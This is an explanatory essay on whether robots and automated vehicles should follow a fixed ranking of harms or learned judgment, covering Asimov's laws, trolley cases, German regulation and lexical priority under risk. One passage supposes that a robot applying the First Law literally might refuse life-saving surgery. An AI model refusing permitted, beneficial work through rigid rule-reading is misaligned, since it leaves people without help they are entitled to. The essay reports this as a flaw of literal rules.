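# Should Robots and Automated Vehicles Follow a Fixed Order of Harms?

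## What a harm ordering is, and what the alternatives are

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical machine, such as a car, a delivery robot, a drone or a humanoid. Industrial robots have been used for decades but have little ability to reason about their surroundings. Embodied AI combines a robot's body with a rough ability to reason, like a chatbot's. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists machines already in use that deliver packages, guard public spaces and help to care for old people. Some of the newest run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that generates movements from camera images and written instructions in much the way a chatbot generates the next word.

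A robot or automated vehicle that moves wrongly can injure someone directly and irreversibly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm through a reader, who may notice the mistake or ignore it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research in the field, traces how software faults, cyberattacks and unsafe decisions lead to physical harm. Perlo and colleagues give a mundane hypothetical example, a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has failed to work out what will happen next. Speed adds to the danger, because a car in city traffic travels several meters before a human supervisor could react.

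Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind observe in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that, until recently, research on robot safety dealt mostly with avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the machine. This work leaves open what the machine should do when it cannot avoid every harm. A dilemma here is a situation in which every available action causes or risks serious harm to someone or something. A harm ordering is a written ranking of kinds of harm that a machine must follow when it cannot avoid them all. The usual example puts people before animals and animals before property.

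### One street, several answers

Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle, carrying packages but no passengers, is driving down a shopping street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, has time for one of two maneuvers. It can brake hard in its lane, and will most likely stop short but may touch the pedestrian. Or it can swerve into the front of a closed and empty shop, which will certainly wreck the window and hurt nobody.

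"People before property" can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading is lexical priority, under which any gain on a higher item outweighs every gain on lower items. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Under lexical priority, the ADS first compares the danger to people from the two maneuvers. Swerving is less dangerous to people, so the vehicle swerves, whatever the damage to the shopfront would cost. It would do so even if the shop were a jeweler's, or if the worst the pedestrian could suffer were a bruise. The ADS would consider property only if the two maneuvers were equally safe for people.

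On the loose reading, harm to people merely counts for more than harm to property. A weighted sum gives each harm a number and picks the action with the lowest total, so a large enough amount of a lesser harm can outweigh a greater one. If braking carried a slight chance of lightly touching a pedestrian and swerving were certain to destroy a shopfront, the sum might favor braking. If the vehicle were moving faster and would strike the pedestrian hard, the sum would favor swerving. The arithmetic matters most when the risk to the pedestrian becomes very small. In practice, engineers build such sums into an objective function, a formula that scores each path the machine could take. They make moral choices when they set the weights, even if nobody describes the work that way. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* sensibly concludes that it is absurd to assign a vehicle a moral duty not to kill,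 but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

Learned judgment uses neither kind of list. Developers train a model on recorded driving or on human feedback, and the model produces the maneuver. On the shopping street, it would probably brake if the human drivers in its data nearly always braked and stayed in their lane. Someone would have to run the model through many versions of the scene to find out, because no document specifies what it will do.

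Ashok Elluswamy, a vice president at the carmaker Tesla, defends this approach in remarks reported in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He says self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and that a network trained on human driving learns human values from the examples. This is persuasive for cases like the puddle, which no one wants to write a rule for, but less so for serious collisions, because ordinary driving supplies few examples of them.

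Some proposals rank something other than harms. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* suggests putting weights on general rules for emergencies (decelerate, avoid humans, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane), because a vehicle can seldom predict accurately what harm a maneuver will do. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford who has worked on the problem with Ford, goes further and declines to weigh victims at all. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes starts from the duty of care that road users owe each other under traffic law. If someone breaks that duty, for instance by running a red light, the vehicle must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, but "without dragging anybody else into it". Gerdes is talking about other road users, but if the principle also covers a shopkeeper's window, and the pedestrian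 stepped out carelessly, the delivery vehicle should brake as hard as it can and stay out of the shop. An ordering by kinds of harm leads to the opposite result, because it ranks harms without regard to who created the danger.

### Asimov's laws, and ways of combining rules with learning

The best-known written ordering for robots comes from fiction, in the three laws of Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two. As worded, the laws follow lexical priority, so any order, however casual, should outweigh any danger to the robot.

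The robot in the story weighs obedience against self-protection instead of ranking one strictly above the other. Two engineers on Mercury send it to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order offhandedly, and the makers have strengthened the Third Law, self-protection, in this model because it is so expensive. Gas near the selenium pool would corrode the robot's iron body. The danger grows as the robot approaches, until at a certain distance the weak order exactly balances the strengthened self-protection, and the robot circles there for hours. Under a strict ranking, it would have gone on into the gas. Asimov is describing a weighted sum with badly chosen weights. The engineers try raising the danger with a chemical that gives off more of the gas, but this only shifts the point of balance for a while. In the end one of them walks out into lethal sunlight, and the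 threat to a human life overrides both lower laws. The robot is therefore a hybrid that puts human safety strictly first and weighs the other two laws against each other.

The laws are also incomplete as a harm ordering. They give no guidance on choosing between two people when the robot can save only one, and they do not mention animals or any property except the robot itself.

Designers can also combine a short fixed order with learned judgment. A learned model proposes several maneuvers, a small separate program rejects any that is worse for people than an available alternative, and the model picks from what remains. The fixed order might contain only that one rule, leaving the model to weigh harm to dogs and shop windows. The program still depends on sensor data. According to Robohub's article, automatic intervention systems sometimes detect objects that do not exist and miss objects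 that do. A strict rule could therefore make a vehicle hit a shopfront to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there.

Designers can also give the written order to the learned model as text. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists, asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Models trained on language have since made this possible. Sermanet and colleagues call such a text a constitution, which sets out rules of safe behavior in ordinary language at the start of the model's instructions.

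The researchers tried Asimov's three laws as one of these texts. The model read descriptions of scenes, some with images, and judged whether an instruction to act broke the laws. The researchers then compared its verdicts with people's judgments of whether the instruction was undesirable. Across the whole test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 85.1% of the time with the laws and 83.6% with no rules. On a set of questions drawn from hospital injury reports, the laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These effects are small and inconsistent. The comparison is also not quite fair, because without rules the models answered a vaguer question, about whether the instruction was desirable. Both models are long out of date. More importantly, a model can recognize that an instruction breaks a rule and still fail to follow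 a ranking when two rules conflict.

The effect of a text also depends on how the model interprets it. In a live demonstration, one model classified cutting a banana as a violation of a rule about fragile items. Rules that leave no room for interpretation cause the opposite problem. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot following the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. Their automatic procedure for repairing rules amended the law to allow for minimizing harm, which is reasonable but replaces a flat prohibition with a weighing of harms.

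The same team proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body, but did not build the full system. Commercial models have since taken over part of this role. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as its safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. A learned model detects the person and stops the robot, even though the behavior looks like a fixed rule. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this kind of feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

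### What the trolley cases were for

Discussions of automated vehicles and unavoidable harm soon turn to the trolley problem, which philosophers devised for other purposes. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) was examining an argument about abortion. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Foot tested it by comparing two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a culprit is found, and a judge can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases weigh one man's life against five, yet most people think the driver should steer toward the one man and are appalled at the idea of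 the judge framing the innocent man.

The doctrine explains this by pointing out that the judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped. Foot came to think this explanation was wrong. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom nobody can move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot instead distinguished the duty to avoid injuring people from the generally weaker duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would injure one man to aid five.

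In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a case that does not fit this account. She replaces the driver with a bystander who can either let five people die or throw a switch and kill one. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, yet Thomson thought it permissible to do so. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. Her trolley problem is to explain why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not.

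So the philosophers were not asking what to do. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays, explains that the problem proper arises from comparing two cases in which the harms are the same and most people's verdicts differ. The verdicts are the starting point, and the work lies in explaining them. Nor is the starting point entirely secure, since Thomson eventually changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch. (German criminal lawyers had used very similar scenes even earlier, to ask when a court should punish someone who kills in an emergency.)

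The idea of using such cases to program vehicles came later. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "Trolley Optimism", an approach that looks for the correct answer to a trolley case and uses it to guide programming. It also describes a related proposal to take the answers from the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website where visitors choose what a car should do in various accidents. One obstacle is that the outcomes in trolley cases are fixed in advance. Foot herself remarked that "in real life the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist", and that the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel.

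Still, a harm ordering that ranks only by category of victim, such as people, animals and property, leaves out how the harm comes about. Foot and Thomson found that this also changes people's verdicts on the cases, even when the number of deaths stays the same.

### Deciding before anyone knows who will be hurt

The tram driver and the bystander choose on the spot, with the victims in view, while a programmer chooses months or years earlier. Lawyers and economists distinguish the ex ante standpoint, before the event, when nobody knows who will be hurt, from the ex post standpoint, after it, when the people are known. Ex ante, the pedestrian on the shopping street or the shopkeeper could be anyone in the city, so a rule can be in everybody's interest because it lowers everybody's risk. Ex post, a rule that seemed fair beforehand can seem cruel, because a particular person now has a broken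 wrist or a repair bill and wants to know why the machine did what it did.

Leaving the matter to a learned model still involves a decision in advance, because someone chooses the training data and the objective and then releases the vehicle. Gerdes makes a similar point about manufacturers who insist they are not programming trolley problems: in an unavoidable collision the car will do something, "whether that behavior is consciously designed or simply emerges" from its rules.

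The question is whether developers, or the governments that regulate them, should rank harms in a strict order in advance, leave the priorities to judgment the machine has learned from data, or combine the two, and if they combine them, where to draw the line. Philosophers have argued over whether anyone should settle such matters before an accident at all. Decision theory bears on whether a strict ranking still makes sense when every harm is only more or less likely. The closest existing human practice is the law of necessity, which can permit or excuse a normally unlawful harm done to prevent a greater one. Several governments have written rules specifically for automated vehicles, and surveys record what the public would prefer. The engineering evidence comes from planners run in simulation, tests of learned models, and the record of machines already on the streets.

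## Arguments for and against deciding before the accident

### The designer decides either way

One argument for writing priorities down is that designers cannot avoid settling them. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, agree with Gerdes that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable collision, whether or not anyone planned the reaction. The matter hardly arose with human drivers, because a swerve in the last half second is a reflex. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, writes that people can determine such responses in advance for the first time in history. If designers are deciding anyway, they should write their priorities down where others can read them.

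The weak step in this argument is the claim that programmers are "deciding anyway". In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over training data. One wants to devote half of it to accidents. The other replies that accidents are rare, and that focusing on them so much could make the car worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, and both want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave accidents out of the training data, even if the car will occasionally veer into five people to spare one. That outcome would be a side effect of how they chose to train the car for everything it will meet, not something they decided on.

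The developers of a learned model decide how it should drive in general, and its crash behavior is a by-product of that decision, so the model is not simply a harm ordering that is hard to read. The developers are still responsible for the crash behavior once they know about it. The drawback that Basl and Behrends describe arises only if the priorities have to enter through the training data, and a separate program that rejects the worst maneuvers uses none of that data.

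A written order is also a less clear guide to what a car will do than it appears. Hölzer (2025), writing in *Enter Technico* from an engineer's perspective, explains that sensors detect small bodies less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student. Anyone can understand the rule "people before property", but they can't tell from it what the car will recognize as a person.

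### A public rule, and who should write it

People can contest a published rule before anyone is hurt, auditors can check vehicles against it, and it applies equally to every manufacturer's cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the German transport minister, wanted guidance on programming to be public for such reasons, and wanted an independent body to review it.

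This assumes that the published sentence determines what the vehicle does. *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), by Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair, disputes this for the existing German and European rules. Lawmakers wrote them in abstract language for human readers, but software needs numbers. A programmer cannot tell from "Protect human life first" whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting someone outranks the certain destruction of a parked car. If the law does not supply the number, the manufacturer has to, and the real decision is again made in private code.

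Equal application is also ambiguous. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) observes that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. A car could treat two groups equally by choosing between them at random or by always staying in its lane, but these two rules would not always lead it to hit the same people.

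Auditors can test a learned model too, by running it through thousands of scenes, but they need a standard for judging its responses. Hölzer notes that testing such systems properly would require a precise definition of ethically acceptable behavior, which nobody yet has. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, proposes a partial remedy in TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. A neutral body would keep a catalog of scenarios with accepted standards and could test vehicles before they go on sale. It could test a learned model this way as easily as a program with a built-in ranking. The case for publicity is therefore a good argument for a written standard, but it doesn't require building the ranking into the machine.

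On who should write the standard, Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair say in the 2025 book to which Hölzer is replying that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". People who share their view argue that the state has a duty to protect life, and that a private company has no authority to distribute deadly risks among strangers. A company also has customers to please. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a 2016 headline reporting that Mercedes planned to let its cars kill pedestrians in dicey situations. He also cites the philosopher John Harris, who holds that priorities in matters of life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons of accidents.

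This argument works only if lawmakers decide, which is doubtful. The Ethics Commission could not agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can only limit the number of deaths, so it recommended further study. When legislators also leave such a question open, manufacturers answer it by default. Showing that lawmakers should decide also does not show what form their decision should take. A parliament could enact a strict ranking, a driving test for learned models or a plain duty to brake. Kasap proposes combining mandatory ethical settings with flexible machine learning.

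### Risks that fall on everyone

The Ethics Commission used compulsory vaccination to show how a rule can be in everyone's interest ex ante. A vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it, but nobody can tell beforehand who they will be, and everyone is safer if everyone has it. The Commission thought programming vehicles to minimize the number of victims could be justified in the same way if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

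The Commission needed such an argument because Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006, in a case about shooting down hijacked planes, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Lütge explains that the people on a hijacked plane can be identified, whereas a programmer does not know who the victims will be. Even so, the Commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It did not allow offsetting, which means counting lives against each other.

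Another version of the argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Suppose a vehicle is heading for five people and could turn toward one. The six know this will happen but not where each of them will be standing. Each has a five-in-six chance of dying if the vehicle goes straight and a one-in-six chance if it turns. All six should want it to turn, even if they care only about themselves.

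This works because each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the places. On real roads, some people never ride in automated vehicles but walk past them every day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule letting cars swerve onto the sidewalk to save their passengers lowers the yearly risk of death for riders from 10 in a million to 6, and raises it for people who only walk from 4 in a million to 5. If the two groups are the same size, the average risk falls from 7 in a million to 5.5 and fewer people die. But the rule leaves the walkers worse off, like people who get a vaccine's side effects without the immunity, so they have no self-interested reason to agree to it.

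Hölzer warns of the same thing on a larger scale, since a system that reduces total crashes could still shift danger from the people in cars to those outside them. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, discusses how to divide risk fairly between the riders of automated vehicles and other people on the road, and adds that conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists may call for a significantly different split. Nyholm describes an earlier version of the problem, published by the philosopher Frances Kamm in 1996, in which a self-driving ambulance is programmed to rush dying patients to the hospital even if it runs into pedestrians on the way. The ambulance might save lives across the town as a whole, but a healthy person who walks to work would bear much of the danger and get little of the benefit.

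A defender of the veil can reply that people behind it do not know whether they are riders or walkers, and so would still choose the lower average risk. Hübner and White reject this reasoning because, in their view, it ignores a fundamental difference between people already involved in an impending crash and uninvolved people whom a swerve would bring into it. Their argument is stronger, because the Commission's condition that everyone's risk must fall equally protects the walkers, and averaging risk behind the veil removes that protection.

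Some rules, such as "people before property", come close to meeting the condition, since everyone has a body to protect and owners can insure their property. A rule for choosing between groups of people is much less likely to meet it, because its effects depend on who usually rides, who usually walks, and where. The argument from equal risk therefore supports ranking people above property far better than it supports any ranking of human victims.

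### Choices that depend on the situation

The Ethics Commission also made a well-known argument against deciding in advance. Under its Rule 8, a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behavior of the people in it, so nobody can standardize the decision or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission had human drivers in mind. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that looks back at the circumstances may decide not to blame the driver. A programmer would have to turn that leniency into a general instruction before knowing the circumstances.

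Rule 8 covers only choices between lives. The Commission did rank people above property, although it saw a similar difficulty there, since damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It kept the ranking because engineers could implement it and because it seemed likely to reduce harm in most cases. Someone who accepts Rule 8 as an objection to ranking human victims can therefore still put people before property.

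The best reply is to find a rule that requires no judgment of the situation, which is stronger than the obvious reply that the vehicle will do something anyway. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because the car will have little information and any tire grip it uses to turn is unavailable for stopping. Hölzer more cautiously argues that braking should be the default until vehicles can reliably estimate the extra danger of a swerve. Davnall's "always" does seem too strong. Swerving into a closed, empty shop looks like a counterexample, although the car would have to reliably detect that nobody was standing behind the glass.

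Rule 8 is also an argument against learned judgment, though a slightly weaker one. The Commission denied that a technical system could replace a responsible driver with the moral capacity to judge correctly, and there is no more reason to think a neural network has that capacity than to think a list of rules does. Its developers also finish training it before the accident, so it too applies a general policy to a situation that nobody foresaw. But it can respond to many more details of the scene than a short list can, which is an advantage if the worry is that a system will be insensitive to circumstances.

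### The cliff road

The Ethics Commission illustrated a second worry with a car on a hillside road where several children are playing. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, the programmer or the self-learning machine would have to make that choice. Even if the choice were correct, someone else would have made it. The Commission feared that people in life-or-death situations would become "heteronomous", meaning subject to decisions imposed from outside, and that the state might end up prescribing the ethically correct way to die.

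The example is moving because the driver could have chosen self-sacrifice. Most people in road accidents have no such choice, including the children on the hillside and a passenger in the back seat, whoever is driving. Someone who boards a bus has already left these decisions to a stranger. Publishing the rule partly answers the worry about the rider, because passengers can read it before getting in. The worry does not apply to a delivery robot with nobody aboard.

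Lütge discusses a similar scene, with a child ahead and a sharp drop to one side. He concludes that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can. This is sensible, but it still means that someone outside the scene decides who is harmed, because the car in his example cannot stop in time and would hit the child.

This objection applies equally to learned judgment, and the Commission's wording includes self-learning machines alongside programmers. Arguably it applies more strongly, because a passenger whose car has learned from other people's driving also lives under an outside decision and cannot look up what it is. Each owner could choose the settings instead, but the owner would then be deciding for the children. According to an article on Robohub, the debate has paid surprisingly little attention to who should decide how the car reacts. The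 question is hard because, as the cliff road example shows, nobody can make the choice only for themselves.

### Whether any list is long enough

Moral particularists object to rules more generally. They hold that no finite list can capture what matters, because a feature that favors an action in one case may count against it in another. There is normally reason to choose a maneuver that would damage only property, for example, but not if the property is a loaded tanker. According to Nyholm, Nassim JafariNaimi argues that real situations are uncertain and their consequences spread widely, so principles that solve invented test cases may fail in similar situations on the road.

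The tanker example is a weaker objection to a fixed order of harms than it first appears, because "people before property" gives the right answer if the program also counts the people whom the spill or fire would injure. The Ethics Commission accepted that consistently minimizing injuries requires estimating those that follow from damage to property. But the short rule then depends on a forecast, which requires judgment.

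Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, doubts the particularist's evidence because he thinks it more plausible that people's differing verdicts on trolley cases do not reflect morally relevant differences at all. If so, a general rule that ignores the fine details of such cases may lose very little. This is a good reason to be wary of programming cars to match verdicts on single cases, or of training them on such verdicts. But it does not answer the tanker example, where the relevant difference is easy to state.

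A particularist would prefer a learned model only if it had something like a sensible person's understanding of what a tanker is and why it matters that a school is nearby. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) deny that machines have this understanding, whether programmers describe the world to them by hand or they learn statistical patterns from data. That claim is harder to defend now because current models can explain from a picture of a tanker why hitting it would be dangerous, although a car has only a fraction of a second to do so. Models are still trained on a finite number of examples, and nobody can list in advance how a model will extend them to new cases.

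Evans and colleagues still see a role for designers. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The effect is discriminatory even though the machine has no opinion about age or sex, so its makers have to limit what it may do. A few firm limits can prevent the worst results without capturing everything that matters, which gives even a convinced particularist a reason to want some written constraints.

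*Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a Confucian account, goes further and argues that no automated vehicle, however sophisticated, can handle moral dilemmas responsibly. It concludes that driverless vehicles should use only closed roads built for them, and that a responsible human should stay in control everywhere else. This position is at least consistent, since it treats rules and learning alike. But it would take driverless taxis off ordinary streets, and it relies on human control in emergencies, when people have the least time to think.

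### Exploiting a known rule

Publishing a rule also lets people exploit it. If delivery vehicles strictly put people before property, a vandal could step off the curb at the right moment to make one swerve into a jeweler's window. More often, pedestrians may cross wherever they like and hold up traffic because they know every driverless car will stop for them. A ranking that ignores fault protects such people as much as anyone else. Hölzer expects that most trolley-like dilemmas on real roads would result from someone breaking the law, and finds it ethically questionable to resolve them by weighing the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger.

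Keeping the priorities unwritten would not prevent this abuse. People learn what the cars do by watching them, and a thousand copies of one learned model are about as predictable as a thousand copies of one rule. An attacker with access to a learned model could also search it for weaknesses its developers never noticed, whereas developers can find and close loopholes in a written rule. Making the cars unpredictable would prevent some of the abuse, but other road users need to know what a car is about to do.

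The harm people can cause by exploiting a vehicle's rules depends on what those rules allow. Someone who steps in front of a vehicle that only brakes can cause a delay and perhaps a rear-end collision, but if the vehicle swerves, they can send it into a window or another person. The risk of exploitation is therefore a much stronger reason to limit rules that permit swerving than to keep the rules secret.

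## Strict rankings when outcomes are uncertain

A programmer implementing "people before property" must first decide what the rule means when a maneuver might hurt someone but isn't certain to. The natural answer is to rank expected harms, where an expected harm is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of injuring one person counts as 0.01 expected injuries.

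Suppose the ADS has a list of n kinds of harm, ordered from most to least important, and estimates the expected harm of each kind, h₁(a) to hₙ(a), for every maneuver a. It compares two maneuvers by the first kind of harm on which their estimates differ, and prefers the maneuver with the lower estimate. Formally, maneuver a ranks above maneuver b if there is some position i where hᵢ(a) < hᵢ(b), and hⱼ(a) = hⱼ(b) for every earlier position j. This definition follows Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, except that Smith ranks values, so larger numbers are better.

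Smith explains why a single score that makes an injury infinitely bad fails when outcomes are uncertain. A doctor must choose among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease, but one has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance and the last a minute chance. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs get the same score and the doctor may pick any of them. A list of scores avoids this problem because its first entry is an ordinary number, and that number is best for the safest drug.

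### Why no single score will do

Most decision theorists start from expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number, its utility, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average. A strict ranking violates one of the theory's axioms, called continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be a street where nothing happens, B a broken shop window and C an injured pedestrian. Under a strict ranking, any chance of C, even one in a trillion, makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

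When risk and damage can vary continuously, no single real-valued score can reproduce the ranking. Suppose one did, with higher scores for better maneuvers. At each level of injury risk, a maneuver that causes no damage must score higher than one that causes a euro of damage, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because every maneuver with a lower risk scores above every maneuver with a higher one. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every level of risk would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because risk can take any real value between 0 and 1, and there are more of those values than there are fractions.

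A computer stores only so many digits, so an engineer could still imitate the ranking by giving injuries a very large weight. If the vehicle rounded injury risk to the nearest billionth, and no crash could do more than a billion euros of damage, any price above a billion billion euros per injury would have the same effect as the strict ranking.

The problem with strict rankings is the choices they lead to, not that giving up continuity is irrational in itself. Smith notes that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms can still be represented mathematically, as lists of numbers in dictionary order. Many people also deny continuity when they think that no minor benefit could justify any risk of a grave harm.

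### The price of a shopfront

In the example of the delivery vehicle on the shopping street, swerving might also carry a small risk of injury, since someone could be standing behind the glass. Using invented figures, braking has an injury risk of 2 in 100,000 and causes no property damage. Swerving has an injury risk of 1 in 100,000 and is certain to cause 200,000 euros of damage. The two lists are (0.00002, 0) for braking and (0.00001, 200,000) for swerving. Swerving has the lower first entry, so the vehicle swerves regardless of the second entries.

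Over 100,000 such encounters, swerving every time prevents one injury on average and does 20 billion euros of damage. The rule therefore implies a price of 20 billion euros per injury averted, though a defender might say that the point of a strict rule is to refuse to put a price on injuries. A city that spent the same money on crossings and street lights would surely prevent more than one injury.

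If a weighted sum prices each injury at 1 million euros, braking costs 20 euros and swerving costs 200,010 euros, so the vehicle brakes. If the vehicle were moving fast enough that braking carried a 30% chance of injury, braking would cost 300,000 euros and the vehicle would swerve.

Under a strict ranking, the lower items on the list also almost never affect the choice, because the injury risks of two real maneuvers nearly always differ slightly. That difference settles the choice even though it may reflect sensor noise more than real danger. The designer cannot confine the ranking to rare emergencies by applying it only when the vehicle cannot avoid every harm, because every trip puts someone at some risk. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the vehicle from leaving the depot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this way of representing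 absolute rules "implausibly fanatical".

### The objection from risk

Philosophers have raised the same objection to absolute moral rules, such as never knowingly punishing an innocent person. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what such a rule requires when an action only might break it, and finds three possible answers.

An absolute rule might forbid any action that has a chance of breaking it, but this would forbid nearly everything, since almost any action might, for example, break a forgotten promise. Or it might forbid only actions that are certain to break it, but then it would hardly ever apply. A vehicle that put people first only when an injury was certain could accept a 99% chance of hitting someone to save an expensive enough shopfront. The remaining option is to set a risk threshold, so that the rule is absolute when the probability of breaking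 it is above that level, and other considerations may outweigh it when the probability is lower.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) describes a puzzle that thresholds create when actions are combined. (This is Michael Smith, not the Martin Smith who wrote *How to Model Lexical Priority*.) Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting. The marksman's moral theory permits shooting a skier who means to kill but absolutely forbids shooting one who is unaware of the danger. If each skier has a probability p of being unaware, and the two cases are independent, the probability that at least one is unaware is 2p − p². Suppose p is 8% and the rule forbids shooting when the risk of shooting an unaware skier is above 10%. The marksman may then shoot either skier, but the rule forbids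 shooting both, because the combined risk is about 15%.

Judging each of the marksman's shots separately would make the verdict depend on how many bullets he uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a marksman with one bullet who can hit both skiers with a single shot. That shot carries the full 15% risk, so it would be forbidden, while shooting the same skiers with two bullets would be allowed. Risk thresholds violate Huemer's general principle that if each of two actions is acceptable whether or not the other takes place, doing both should be acceptable.

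His own solution is to give up strict priority. An action that is certain to break a rule has a finite weight W counted against it, and an action that has probability p of breaking the rule has p × W counted against it. This is a weighted sum, though W can be very large.

### Replies that ignore very small risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance with two tools that decision theorists already have. These are a list of separate values and a threshold below which a decision-maker may ignore risks as too small, or *de minimis*. Martin Smith builds on both. Driving to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, for example, carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Under a strict ranking, if that risk counts, the headache never matters, however bad it is. Smith thinks even a perfect reasoner therefore has a motive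 to ignore tiny risks, since attending to them keeps other things of value from being considered.

Lee-Stronach leaves the ignored risks out of the description of the problem, while Smith keeps them in it and ignores them only when ranking the actions. The difference matters for a machine that constantly receives new information. Suppose an ADS assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a child standing behind a parked van, and ignores risks below 1 in 1,000. Then a ball rolls out, which rules out possibilities that together had 99% of the probability. The probability of the child rises to 1 in 100, which is above the threshold, but a vehicle that had deleted the child from its model could not make this correction.

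On the shopping street, a fixed threshold can make a tiny change in risk reverse the vehicle's choice. If the ADS ignores injury risks below 3 in 100,000, it treats both maneuvers as safe for people, compares the damage, and brakes, which seems reasonable. But if the injury risk from braking rises from 2.9 to 3.1 in 100,000, an increase of two in a million, the vehicle swerves, however much the shop is worth.

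The ignored risks also add up. A fleet with 1,000 such encounters a day has 365,000 a year, so an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 per encounter gives about 3.7 expected extra injuries a year. Ignoring that risk may well be right in the original shopfront case, since preventing those injuries would mean 73 billion euros of damage. But the threshold excludes small risks regardless of what it would cost to prevent them, so the vehicle would make the same choice if swerving destroyed only a 5-euro traffic cone. The fleet would then cause the 3.7 expected injuries to save about 1.8 million euros' worth of cones, or half a million euros per injury, which is a bad trade if the injuries are severe.

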